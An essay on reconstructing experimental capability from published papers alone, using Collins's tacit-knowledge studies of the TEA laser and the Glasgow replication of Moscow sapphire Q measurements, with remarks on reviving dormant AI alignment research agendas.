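# Reconstructing experimental capability from published papers alone

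## What papers record and what experimenters learn from each other

Reconstructing experimental capability means regaining the ability to run a line of experiments from the documents its developers left, without their help. It is needed when the originator, the person or group that first made a method work, has died, retired, moved to other work or stopped answering questions. A methods section is meant to let a competent stranger repeat the work, and for routine procedures it often does. It may not be enough for new and difficult procedures, because experimenters learn much of what they know by visiting, watching and questioning each other. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pass on through contact and that nobody has put, or nobody can put, into words, formulas or diagrams.

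### Polanyi's idea and Collins's working definition

The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with ordinary skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she may ride well even with a wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that when we attend to a whole, we rely on particulars we are not attending to. A batsman watching the ball relies on his feel for the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Recognition works the same way. Textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

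Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions succeed only through the pupil's own intelligent effort, by which the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to tell. A teacher who gives instructions has therefore not put the skill itself into words. Someone who works from a paper, with no author to ask, depends entirely on this effort.

Polanyi later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, points out that this could mean either that people cannot tell everything at one particular time or that they can never tell it. The difference matters for reconstruction because a detail the originators could have written down with another week's work is missing through a fault of documentation, whereas no archive will ever hold knowledge that cannot be put on paper.

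Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, was studying how physicists learned to build a new laser when a referee told him that his topic was tacit knowledge, as he recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. His working definition of the term, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), is knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not conveyed, or cannot convey, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. His cases include the TEA laser, a gas laser that nobody could get to work from articles alone, as he told Physics Today in its *Q&A* (2021), and a Moscow measurement on sapphire that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat.

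### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

Collins distinguishes five things that an experimenter may pick up on a visit. The example of a stranger who wants to reproduce a village baker's loaf from the baker's written recipe illustrates most of them.

Experimenters may leave a detail out of a paper because they want to keep it secret or because there isn't room for it. Collins calls such details concealed knowledge in either case.

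A new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and mismatched salience occurs when two experimenters focus on different ones. Neither is keeping a secret. For example, a baker who works in a cold kitchen doesn't think to mention the water temperature, while a stranger with a warm kitchen asks only about the kneading. Spending an hour in the same room usually resolves the mismatch.

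Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that people can show but cannot adequately describe. For example, "smooth and elastic" describes many doughs, but a baker can let someone feel the right one.

Unrecognised knowledge is harder to record, because the baker does not know he has it. He always feeds the hens after mixing, which happens to give the dough the twenty-minute rest it needs. An apprentice who copies his routine will also let the dough rest, and neither of them will notice that the apprentice has learned something important. Collins's own example is the varnish that Stradivarius passed on to his apprentices. Its importance was recognised only centuries later.

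Speech is the best example of uncognizable knowledge. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and they acquired the ability by living among speakers. Collins thinks that aspects of experimental practice are similar. He concedes that this is the contentious kind of knowledge, since anyone who expects science to explain all human abilities one day will regard it as unrecognised knowledge that hasn't been explained yet. He also thinks the dispute makes little difference in the laboratory, because new experiments always pass through a stage in which nobody fully understands them.

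These distinctions affect what a rebuilder can learn by writing to a distant author. A willing author can reveal a secret by letter, and can correct a mismatch in what the two consider important if the rebuilder happens to ask the right question, but the rebuilder will not learn about the twenty-minute rest this way.

Collins names four ways in which difficult procedures become routine. Scientists who mix with one another come to find obvious what was not obvious before. Researchers work out why a step matters, so people can write it down. A skill spreads through a community without being put into words. Or somebody packages the experiment as turnkey apparatus, so the user no longer needs the skill. Once the originators and everyone they trained have gone, the first and third stop, leaving only what researchers have explained since and what the originators packaged before they left. Released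 code is the closest equivalent to turnkey apparatus in computational work.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by why people have not written it down. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not, which includes secrets and cases of mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge involves the human body and brain, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book, gives the example of how close one may walk to a stranger without seeming rude, which differs between countries and changes over time with no written code. The three kinds usually occur together. For example, a cyclist in traffic needs both balance and a sense of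 when drivers will give way.

According to Collins, people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and could not do so for collective knowledge as far as anyone can foresee. The claim about somatic knowledge needs some care. Polanyi offered a formula for riding a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider should take a curve on the side of the lean with a radius r that follows

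r ∼ v²/α

No human can ride by following this formula, though Collins supposes that a robot with faster reactions might. Writing down a bodily skill may therefore help a machine without helping a human reader. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's ability to ride would not make a rider's own knowledge any less tacit, and that Collins has shifted from discussing what the rider knows to discussing the nature of the task. The objection seems right about human knowledge. But a rebuilder mainly wants the task done, so it is useful to know which parts a machine could take over.

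Other critics dispute the categories at either end of Collins's scheme, relational and collective knowledge. Taber thinks relational knowledge does not belong there, because it is explicit to the person who has it and the person who lacks it is simply ignorant. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) also questions the definition of this category and proposes another name for it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks it deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. Critics of the collective category question whether such knowledge exists. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows people interacting but does not establish any collective fact. Taber asks why social cues that people can read could not, in principle, be codified. If Turner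 and Taber are right, more knowledge can be written down than Collins believes.

For reconstruction, Taber's remarks on learning to ride matter more than the classification. He thinks learners get their balance chiefly from their own falls, and an experienced companion saves them some bruises. Collins accepts that rediscovery must be possible, since somebody was the first to ride. On this view, rebuilders who have no contact with experienced experimenters can still acquire the skill, but they need more time and more failed attempts. However, a rider always notices a fall, whereas an experiment that has gone slightly wrong may still produce a plausible number, leaving the rebuilder with no sign of the error to learn from.

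Machine-learning researchers have borrowed Collins's three terms and changed their meaning. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts the decisions missing from a paper by what would recover them:

- relational: the code of neighbouring papers, those that the paper cites or that cite it;
- somatic: running the code and watching what happens, for example in the training logs;
- collective: comparison of many implementations across the community, which brings out conventions such as the standard way to prepare data.

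This scheme doesn't require people to talk to each other, which makes it attractive for work whose originators are gone. But its definition of a tacit decision already assumes that such decisions can be recovered without talking to the originators. It counts a decision as tacit only if these resources are enough to recover it, so it excludes anything only the originators knew.

### Why authors leave things out

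Papers leave out some details because journals limit length. Online supplements and code archives have eased the limit, but someone still has to take the time to fill them. Researchers also publish to establish that they were first, and for that they need only the result and enough of the method to be credible. Writing a full manual would take weeks longer and add little to the claim. A group that plans more papers with the same apparatus also has a competitive reason to keep its tricks to itself for a while.

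By convention, authors also write up research as a story that leads from a question to an answer, and leave out the attempts that led nowhere. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) calls this loss the "Storytelling Tax". It adds that authors choose the level of detail that will convince a reviewer, and that the accompanying code usually comes without the instructions needed to run it. Researchers who work with AI agents (language models that plan and run code over many steps) now generate a text record of their failures and changes of plan as they work, but there is no established practice for preserving it.

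Collins notes that authors rarely say how hard the work was, an omission that would be easy to fix. Someone who thought it took a minute to learn to ride a bicycle would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles cannot be ridden. A rebuilder who does not know whether to expect ten failures or two hundred is in much the same position.

Better rules and incentives could reduce all of these omissions, but they can do very little when authors have not noticed that a step matters. In a young field, there may be many such steps.

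### Release states and ways of repeating a result

The written record of a research group is everything it leaves that others can read or run without its members: papers, supplements, notebooks, code, data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour. The amount of the record that is available varies by result, and a result's release state is the set of parts that are available.

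| Release state | What the rebuilder has | What the rebuilder must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Text, figures and any supplement | All the code, and every setting that the authors did not mention |
| Paper with code and data | The program and its inputs as well | How to run the program on present-day machines, how to train the models again, and why the authors chose their settings |
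| Paper, code, data and trained weights | The finished models as well | Why the authors chose their settings, and how to tell whether the method is working on a new model |

Any of these states can occur with or without contact with the authors. A group that has only the paper but can call a helpful author may be better placed than a group that has a complete archive but nobody to ask.

Reproduction means obtaining a reported result again by any method faithful to the original. Suppose a paper reports a network that identifies birds in photographs with 90 percent accuracy. Downloading and running the original program is a rerun. Writing a new program from the paper's description is a reimplementation. A replication repeats the experiment with new materials, subjects or models, in this case perhaps new photographs or a different network, to see whether the finding holds. Usage varies between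 fields, and many authors call all of these "replication".

Rerunning the original code and reimplementing the method from the paper test different things. An undocumented detail is a choice that affects the result and is missing from the paper, whether or not it appears in the code. A rerun can reproduce such details, along with any bugs, without anyone noticing. A successful rerun therefore shows that the code works but gives little evidence about whether the paper was sufficient, which a reimplementation does test. When a replication fails, the finding may be wrong or the replicators may lack some know-how. Collins lists their options: give up, run more experiments, arrange a visit with the originators, or announce that they cannot confirm the result. If the originators are unavailable, a visit is impossible and the doubt is harder to resolve.

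### Results, capability and dormant agendas

A team can reproduce the 90 percent figure and still lack the originators' experimental capability, which is the ability to run a line of experiments, judge the results and carry out the next ones. Suppose the team then applies the method to a new network and gets no effect. The method may have reached its limit, or one setting may be off by a factor of ten. The originators might recognise the pattern at once because they had seen it many times in unpublished runs. The team lacks that experience, like Polanyi's medical student who has the list of symptoms but has not yet seen the patients.

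Releasing more material with a paper does not automatically close the gap. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), which concerns AI agents in astronomy, argues that the difficulty is understanding why a given parameter suits a particular dataset and scientific question. Astronomers often acquire that judgement through training, convention and experience, but AI systems do not automatically gain it even with the paper, data and code.

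The gap matters most for a dormant agenda, a research programme that nobody is actively working on but whose written record survives. A programme can go dormant because its funding ends, its team breaks up, or its members come to find another approach more promising. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is young, and a line of work in it can depend on a handful of people. If one of its agendas stops and later looks worth resuming, the new team may find the papers, some of the code and perhaps none of the models. In an active programme, newcomers can ask colleagues about what the record leaves out. Those who revive a dormant one have to get the same knowledge from the record or rediscover it by experiment, which takes time they would not have needed if the programme had continued.

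## Interviews with laboratories that copied the TEA laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, and physicists elsewhere tried to build their own. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how each laboratory he could find had learned to build one. The case is useful for studying reconstruction because the builders all had the published articles and could easily tell whether a copy worked. They could also telephone one another, which makes it harder to tell from the study what they could have done with the articles alone.

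### An even discharge at atmospheric pressure

In a gas laser, an electric current gives energy to the molecules of a gas, and light passing through the gas takes up that energy and grows stronger. In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power from these lasers by raising the gas pressure, which packs more molecules into the same volume. At a few torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr), the current spreads through the gas as an even glow, but at higher pressures it tends to collapse into an arc, a thin bright channel like a spark, and the gas outside the channel receives hardly any energy.

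When the Canadians announced their carbon dioxide laser, nobody else had got a laser to run much above half an atmosphere. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". The current crosses the laser from side to side, a few centimetres, which keeps the voltage manageable, and the current pulses are too short for an arc to build up. In the first version, the "pin-bar" laser, the current ran from a row of pins to a metal bar, and each pin had its own resistor to limit its current. Later "double-discharge" lasers had two smooth electrodes, and a weak preliminary discharge ionised the gas between them just before the main pulse.

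The equipment was cheap. Collins put its cost at £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could make another in a few days, while a double-discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining.

### How Collins found the laboratories

In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. This method can miss a group that works in isolation, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers citing the original articles. These checks found three,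 four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list.

He later interviewed physicists at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain, including the Canadian laboratory, which he called "Origin". He called the British defence laboratory that helped most of the others "Grimbledon". The interviews usually included a tour and much technical talk, and he used visible differences between the lasers to ask where each feature had come from.

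Collins judged whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another by whether the learner's laser worked. He told Physics Today that the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. He had no such test for the gravitational-wave detectors he was also studying, because physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

### What reading and visiting achieved

Most British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 about a "Plywood Laser", named after a version whose cavity was a plywood box. A journal had already rejected Origin's first article because a referee did not find it particularly interesting. The first journal article appeared that June, and about thirteen papers citing it came out each quarter after that.

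Nobody Collins interviewed had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory in the study except Origin had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Collins mapped twelve links through which the laboratories had obtained information for their early lasers. Four involved someone working at the source laboratory for a time, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement.

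Contact did not guarantee success, and builders often failed after a visit and had to visit or telephone again. One British group outside the sample made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up. Even the owners of large lasers had trouble with them. One physicist said that laboratories normally did not demonstrate their large lasers, which might work one day in five.

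Whether a laboratory could get help depended largely on personal ties. Of the twelve links between laboratories, six followed earlier exchanges about other matters, and five came about through direct or indirect acquaintance. The last began with a letter to a laboratory where the writer had no connection, and that relationship was fragile until students went to work there.

### Electrodes and inductance

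One model of double-discharge laser needed electrodes with a particular curve, called a Rogowski profile, which keeps the electric field uniform in the middle and stops it concentrating at the edges. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

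The equations completely specified the shape of the electrodes. The laboratory that followed them did not know how far it could depart from that shape, and neither, it seems, did the source laboratory, which could have found out only by trying worse electrodes. A group whose laser already works has little reason to do so.

Inductance caused the opposite problem, because it mattered and builders did not know that it did. The inductance of a circuit opposes changes in its current. When a capacitor charged to a voltage V begins to discharge through a circuit with inductance L, the current I at first rises at the rate

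dI/dt = V/L

A TEA laser needs a fast pulse, since a slow one gives an arc time to form. Doubling the inductance halves the rate at which the current starts to rise. A physicist at Origin told Collins that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then considered quite insignificant. He could see this only because of his previous experience.

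Collins gave Physics Today a related example in 2021, the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but usually not the distances between them, so someone working from one would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long and its inductance too high. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A visitor could copy the frame without knowing what it was for.

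In the same interview Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information about the laser. In 1974 he had been much harsher, writing that the early articles were meant to claim priority and do little else. The 1974 account deserves more weight because he wrote it soon after he interviewed the laboratories. The difference matters because failing to build a laser from a sketchy announcement is weaker evidence against written instructions than failing with a good manual.

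### Withheld knowledge and knowledge nobody had

Deliberate withholding could explain many of the failures, and Collins found many examples of it. A member of Origin told him that a published article always proves that its authors have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another physicist complained of a growing number of "pseudo publications", which look like full scientific articles but withhold information.

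Laboratories were similarly guarded with visitors. None refused a visit, but some showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered questions but volunteered nothing, which let them appear open because visitors often did not know what to ask. One physicist said that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins got such admissions only by asking detailed technical questions.

Much of the laboratories' reserve came from competition. Small university groups feared that better-equipped laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead of them, and one group had lost a grant because its proposal resembled another university's. Among the six British laboratories other than Grimbledon, eight of the fifteen possible pairs did not know of each other's work on the laser. Even after Collins told them the names, they arranged no new contacts. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little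 to fear from the universities, and Collins thought this was why it was willing to help them.

Other failures occurred because the people who had built working lasers did not understand them well enough to tell a visitor which features to copy, even if they held nothing back. One developer said his group had added trigger wires to disturb the electric field. The wires improved the discharge, but not for the reason the group had expected. One physicist had four conflicting theories of how the lasers worked. Some versions of the laser seemed to depend on electrons from the preliminary pulse, and others on its ultraviolet light.

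The thin early articles fit the withholding explanation best. The transformer fits the other explanation, since people can hardly conceal the importance of a part they think unimportant. The electrode case probably does too, because the source laboratory handed over the equations and Collins gives no sign that it exaggerated their accuracy on purpose. Either explanation could account for the exact copy that failed. Collins did not count how often each cause occurred, so we cannot tell from his interviews how much of the difficulty would have disappeared if every author had written down everything he knew. A group that wants others to revive its work would presumably share more than these competitors did.

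### Middlemen and the later account

All the laboratories that passed the skill on had built a working laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. He concluded that nobody could pass on the skill without having practised it.

Collins stated the findings more firmly in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. No scientist had succeeded in building the laser from written sources alone or with a middleman as informant. Even learners who were in touch with a successful builder, and appeared to be getting information freely, were unlikely to succeed without extended contact and sometimes failed anyway. Collins added that the knowledge passed invisibly, since builders did not know whether they had acquired it until they tried to make a laser work.

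The middleman finding matters for reconstruction because a middleman is in much the same position as an archivist or former colleague who knows the documents but never ran the experiment. But the evidence for it in the 1974 paper is slight. The paper mentions only the two failures, and either middleman may have received an incomplete account from a laboratory that was withholding information.

The claim about extended contact also doesn't quite match the earlier figures. Eight of the twelve links involved no long stay, so the claim holds only if repeated visits and calls count as extended contact. Collins also wrote that every successful builder had obtained a crucial component of the knowledge through contact. The interviews established that the contact took place, but the claim that it supplied something crucial is an inference. That inference is most convincing where someone can name what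 was passed on, as with the frame that held the capacitor.

### Small numbers and open telephone lines

Collins studied only twelve laboratories and one device, and he did not claim that they were typical. He called the field "untypically suitable" for illustrating his argument because it was new and much of the skill showed in visible apparatus. He was also partly a participant, sometimes finding himself carrying information between laboratories. He once did this deliberately to see whether they would contact each other, but they did not.

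A larger difficulty is that a group that failed with the articles could telephone someone who had a working laser, which was far easier than experimenting alone for another year. Because the study describes builders who could get help, it cannot show whether a determined group with only the papers would have succeeded in three years or in ten.

Collins conceded that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it, and his own evidence makes this plausible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design had apparently not occurred to them. Skilled groups working on the same problem were evidently close to a solution, and a similar group that also had the articles should have had a better chance of finding one.

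Later builders also learned from the literature that the laser could work. Even an article with too little detail to build from can keep a rebuilder from giving up too soon. Origin's inventors had persevered despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly succeed. Years later, a physicist whose laboratory regularly tried to build helium–neon lasers, another type of gas laser, told Collins that nobody would believe such a laser could work without already knowing that it did.

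### A detailed article and later amateur plans

The *Review of Scientific Instruments* published an unusually full description of a double-discharge laser, which allowed a fairer test of written instructions. It included scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates for the shapes, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers, and instructions for making a tool to do the difficult machining. Collins knew of one American university laboratory that was trying to build the laser from this description.

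The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. It then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them. Collins's 1974 paper went to press before the outcome was known. A success would not have contradicted his finding, because the builders had spoken to the authors and so could not have shown that the article alone was enough. Origin and another North American laboratory had also sold patent rights to two manufacturers, and gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy.

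Amateurs now build related lasers at home, many from published plans. Most choose nitrogen lasers, which are easier to make than carbon dioxide lasers because they amplify light so strongly that they need no mirrors. Goldwasser (1994), in *Home-Built Nitrogen (N2) Laser*, recommends a design that *Scientific American* published in June 1974, the year of Collins's paper. He considers success "almost certain" for readers who keep to its dimensions, materials and methods, and warns them to change nothing until the laser works. The design runs at low pressure, which avoids part of the difficulty the TEA builders faced.

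Goldwasser's guide also collects reports from readers. One of them, David Grace, built a laser that runs in open air from three aluminium plates, a plastic sheet and metal rails from a hardware store. He found that a coil in the circuit could have one turn or fifty without changing the result, but he had to align the rails until sparks ran evenly along the gap. The people who copied the TEA laser in 1971 needed these facts about tolerance. Another builder says he knew nothing about lasers a few months before his worked. Such reports probably overstate the success rate, since people whose lasers failed have less reason to write in. The builders could also write to one another, and few say whether they did.

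Goldwasser also describes a French nitrogen laser for which Bruno Godard claimed a peak power of almost ten megawatts. Godard's paper gives few dimensions, and Goldwasser knows of nobody who has duplicated the results. The contrast with the *Scientific American* design suggests that success in copying a laser depends heavily on whether the author was writing for people who meant to build it, although Godard's laser was also more ambitious.

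Some amateurs still need help from a person. According to Hackaday's *The Devil Is in the Details for This Open Air Laser* (2021), Jay Bowles had a few false starts with an air laser, then contacted another enthusiast who had built one. Bowles's laser turned out to need only slight adjustments. One step a newcomer would hardly have guessed was sanding the electrodes, which he had made from hex keys, with 500-grit paper. That step is now in print, and so are warnings to expect some trouble. Hackaday's *Got Junk?* (2025) tells readers that an air laser with razor-blade electrodes will take "a little fiddling" to get working. The builder of the laser in Instructables' *TEA Nitrogen Laser*, which also uses air, sends readers to Goldwasser's guide before they start.

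Laser Kids' *Homemade CO2 TEA laser* is the set of amateur plans closest to the laser Collins studied. It describes a small carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure when the gas mixture contains helium, and at up to about 300 torr without it. The builder must use low-inductance capacitors and wide aluminium strips for the connections, and keep the inductance of the whole power supply as low as possible. The electrodes are filed, rounded and then polished by hand. A bent electrode is useless, but an electrode with only its edges bevelled and rounded will work, though less evenly than one with the full curve.

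These instructions cover the two problems that had caused trouble for professional laboratories around 1970, the inductance that builders overlooked and the accuracy that the electrodes needed. By the time the instructions were written, physicists and amateurs had learned enough about the laser to explain both in words. But the plans come from someone who already had a working laser, and a reader who succeeded with them today would also be drawing on decades of published work that the first copiers did not have.

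## Twenty years to repeat a Moscow measurement of sapphire

People who copied the TEA laser could easily tell when they had failed, but physicists measuring how long a crystal rings can't, because even a clumsy measurement gives a number. From about 1980, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire rings far longer than anyone elsewhere could make it ring. Nobody in the West matched the Moscow figures until a group at Glasgow University did in the summer of 1999. Collins went to Glasgow to interview and watch the physicists. They had first tried without help and then with a Moscow physicist present, so the case allows a before-and-after comparison that the laser study lacked.

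### The quality factor

The quality factor, Q, describes how slowly a vibration dies away. If an object vibrates f times a second, and the amplitude takes τ seconds to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), then

Q = πfτ

The small sapphire cylinders in these experiments vibrate at around 40 kHz, or 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a Q of 10⁸ gives τ = 10⁸/(π × 40,000), or about 800 seconds (13 minutes). A Q of 2×10⁷ gives under 3 minutes, and the highest value the Moscow group claimed, 4×10⁸, gives 53 minutes. Collins mentions ringdown times of tens of years in his article, which doesn't fit the formula, but his remark that a good crystal needs about twenty minutes of measurement does fit.

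Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because materials that damp vibrations strongly produce more thermal noise. In the 1990s sapphire looked like the best material known. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) explains that sapphire later lost that position for room-temperature detectors because it expands too much when it warms. The Japanese detector KAGRA uses sapphire at very low temperatures, where this expansion matters less.

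An experimenter never measures the crystal alone. Braginsky and Mitrofanov (2002), in *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire*, write the losses as a sum:

1/Q = 1/Q(material) + 1/Q(surface) + 1/Q(support)

If the material's own Q is 4×10⁸, but the surface and the support together lose seven times as much energy as the material does, the experimenter will measure only 5×10⁷. Most of the skill lies in holding the crystal so that very little energy escapes through the support.

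### From Moscow to Glasgow and Stanford

Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to repeat the Moscow measurements, and none got above about 5×10⁷. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading.

Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire that he said could reach 10⁸. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty suspensions, each at several pressures, but their best reading was about 2×10⁷. When they emailed him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them.

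Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after a week in which the group spent ninety hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, which answered the suspicion that only Russian crystals could ring so long. Collins heard that by September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. That person had been in the room during Checkhov's visits, so the Stanford result shows that the skill could be passed on in person, but not whether someone could have learned it from the published papers alone.

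The success came after both a change of crystal and another week of Checkhov's help, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Three weeks of failure with a poor specimen are weak evidence about technique. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay, and he gives no figure for how many of the twenty years Western laboratories spent trying.

### What the Glasgow group learned by watching

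The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamps the ends above it. He pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to track how the ringing decays. Each of these steps can go slightly wrong. Collins classified what the group learned from Checkhov into the kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact.

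| What Checkhov showed | Collins's kind |
|---|---|
| Use the shortest possible suspension | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
| Accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
| Readjust the clamp again and again by tiny amounts | Ostensive, for the degree of care |
| Hang the crystal on fine Chinese silk | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
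| Put a thin film of animal fat between thread and crystal | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Keep trying for days after the readings settle | Outside the five kinds: knowledge of how hard the task is |

The Glasgow group had used suspensions about as long as those planned for full-scale detectors, a sensible choice for detector designers. But a thread has its own natural frequencies, and if one is close to the crystal's, the thread drains energy from the crystal. A short thread's natural frequencies are further apart, so one is less likely to fall near the crystal's by chance.

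The group had also pumped for two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov halved that time and accepted ten or a hundred times more residual gas, because he could learn most of what he needed at the higher pressure. He pumped down to the best vacuum only for the final reading, which left time for more attempts.

The thread and the clamp affected each other. The Glasgow team had been using steel piano wire. The Moscow group had found by trial that their Chinese silk worked better than other silks, and that tungsten wire might double the Q if it was polished to the right degree, but nobody could describe what that degree was. Tungsten was also harder to clamp. "Donald", Collins's name for the leader of the Glasgow team, thought silk was more forgiving because it compresses in the clamp.

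Checkhov greased the silk in two ways. In one, he rubbed lard into a thicker thread, wiped it, and briefly hung the crystal in it to leave a narrow track of fat on the crystal. He then rehung the crystal on the fine thread, which sat in the track. In the other, he drew the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists chose to use the ear, but found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on which thread. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. After one disappointing run, a member of the group told Collins that there had probably not been quite enough grease, judging by the look of the band.

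Donald thought patience was the main lesson. His group used to experiment for a morning, get the same Q several times and feel tempted to accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, making one small change after another, before he believed a figure like that.

Much of this could have been written in a letter, such as "use a short thread", "don't waste time on the vacuum" and "a steady reading may still be wrong". Collins also classifies the items loosely. Most fall under two or three kinds, and he does not decide whether the vacuum and the thread length were details someone left out or details nobody thought to mention. His best example of something people had to see is the right amount of grease.

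### The fatty film in the 1985 book

Vladimir Braginsky, who led the Moscow group, had described the grease in *Systems with Small Dissipation*, a book he wrote with two colleagues that appeared in English in 1985. It says that "a fatty film (e.g., pork fat)" between fibre and crystal is important. It also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it as schematic.

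The Glasgow group already greased their suspensions with a commercial product called Apiezon. They evidently knew that some grease belonged there, but not which kind, how thin a layer, or how much depended on it. When a book describes many precautions as important, readers can't tell from it which ones, if neglected, could worsen the result by a factor of five.

Measurements can supply part of what the word "important" leaves out. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, tested a sapphire cylinder in Western Australia on niobium wires of slightly different lengths, with and without grease:

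| Wire length | Q, clean | Q, greased |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 1.0×10⁷ | 5.5×10⁷ |
| 36.5 mm | 2.0×10⁷ | 9.0×10⁷ |
| 37.5 mm | 1.0×10⁸ | 1.5×10⁸ |
| 38.0 mm | 2.9×10⁷ | 9.5×10⁷ |

On clean sapphire, changing the wire length by half a millimetre can turn a reading as good as Glasgow's into one as bad as those the West had been getting for years. Grease improved the readings at every length, most of all when the length was wrong. This table would show a reader where to spend effort.

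The Moscow book also contained a formula for the loss through the wire. Apart from a small correction, the loss varies with the wire's length l as

l / (1 − cos(2ωl/v))

where ω is 2πf and v is the speed of waves in the wire. The loss peaks whenever the wire is a whole number of half-wavelengths long. But Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, note that the formula agrees with experiment only qualitatively, and that the book's authors had said so themselves. Their measured values were almost ten times better than the predicted ones. Bourhill and his colleagues had to make a new suspension for every length they tried, and the position of the loop could shift each time. They treated each reading as a lower limit for that length.

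After 1999 the recipe appeared in ordinary technical documents. Braginsky and Mitrofanov's slides for a detector meeting in 2002 gave it in a few lines: silk or polished metal, a length near the one at which the wire absorbs the least energy, and a layer of grease. Willems and Busby (2003), in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, mentioned in passing that they had polished their wires and "greased" them "with lard". They worked at Caltech, one of the laboratories that had failed before, and measured a Q of at least 2×10⁸ in two sapphires of 40 kg each, though by then they could also ask colleagues who had succeeded.

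### The experimenter's regress and one-sided errors

Experimenters usually know that a difficult procedure has worked because the result falls in the expected range. They cannot use that test when they disagree about what the result should be. To find out whether gravitational waves of a certain strength reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector, but to know that a detector is good, they must know whether it should be registering waves. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress, and his main example is Joseph Weber's early claim to have detected gravitational waves. According to Nautilus, physicists had agreed by 1975 that the claim was unsubstantiated, though Weber did not accept their criticisms.

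Critics doubt that the problem is common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Allan Franklin argues that Weber's case is not typical of physics experiments. He adds that the laser is not evidence for a regress, because nobody ever doubted whether a given laser was working.

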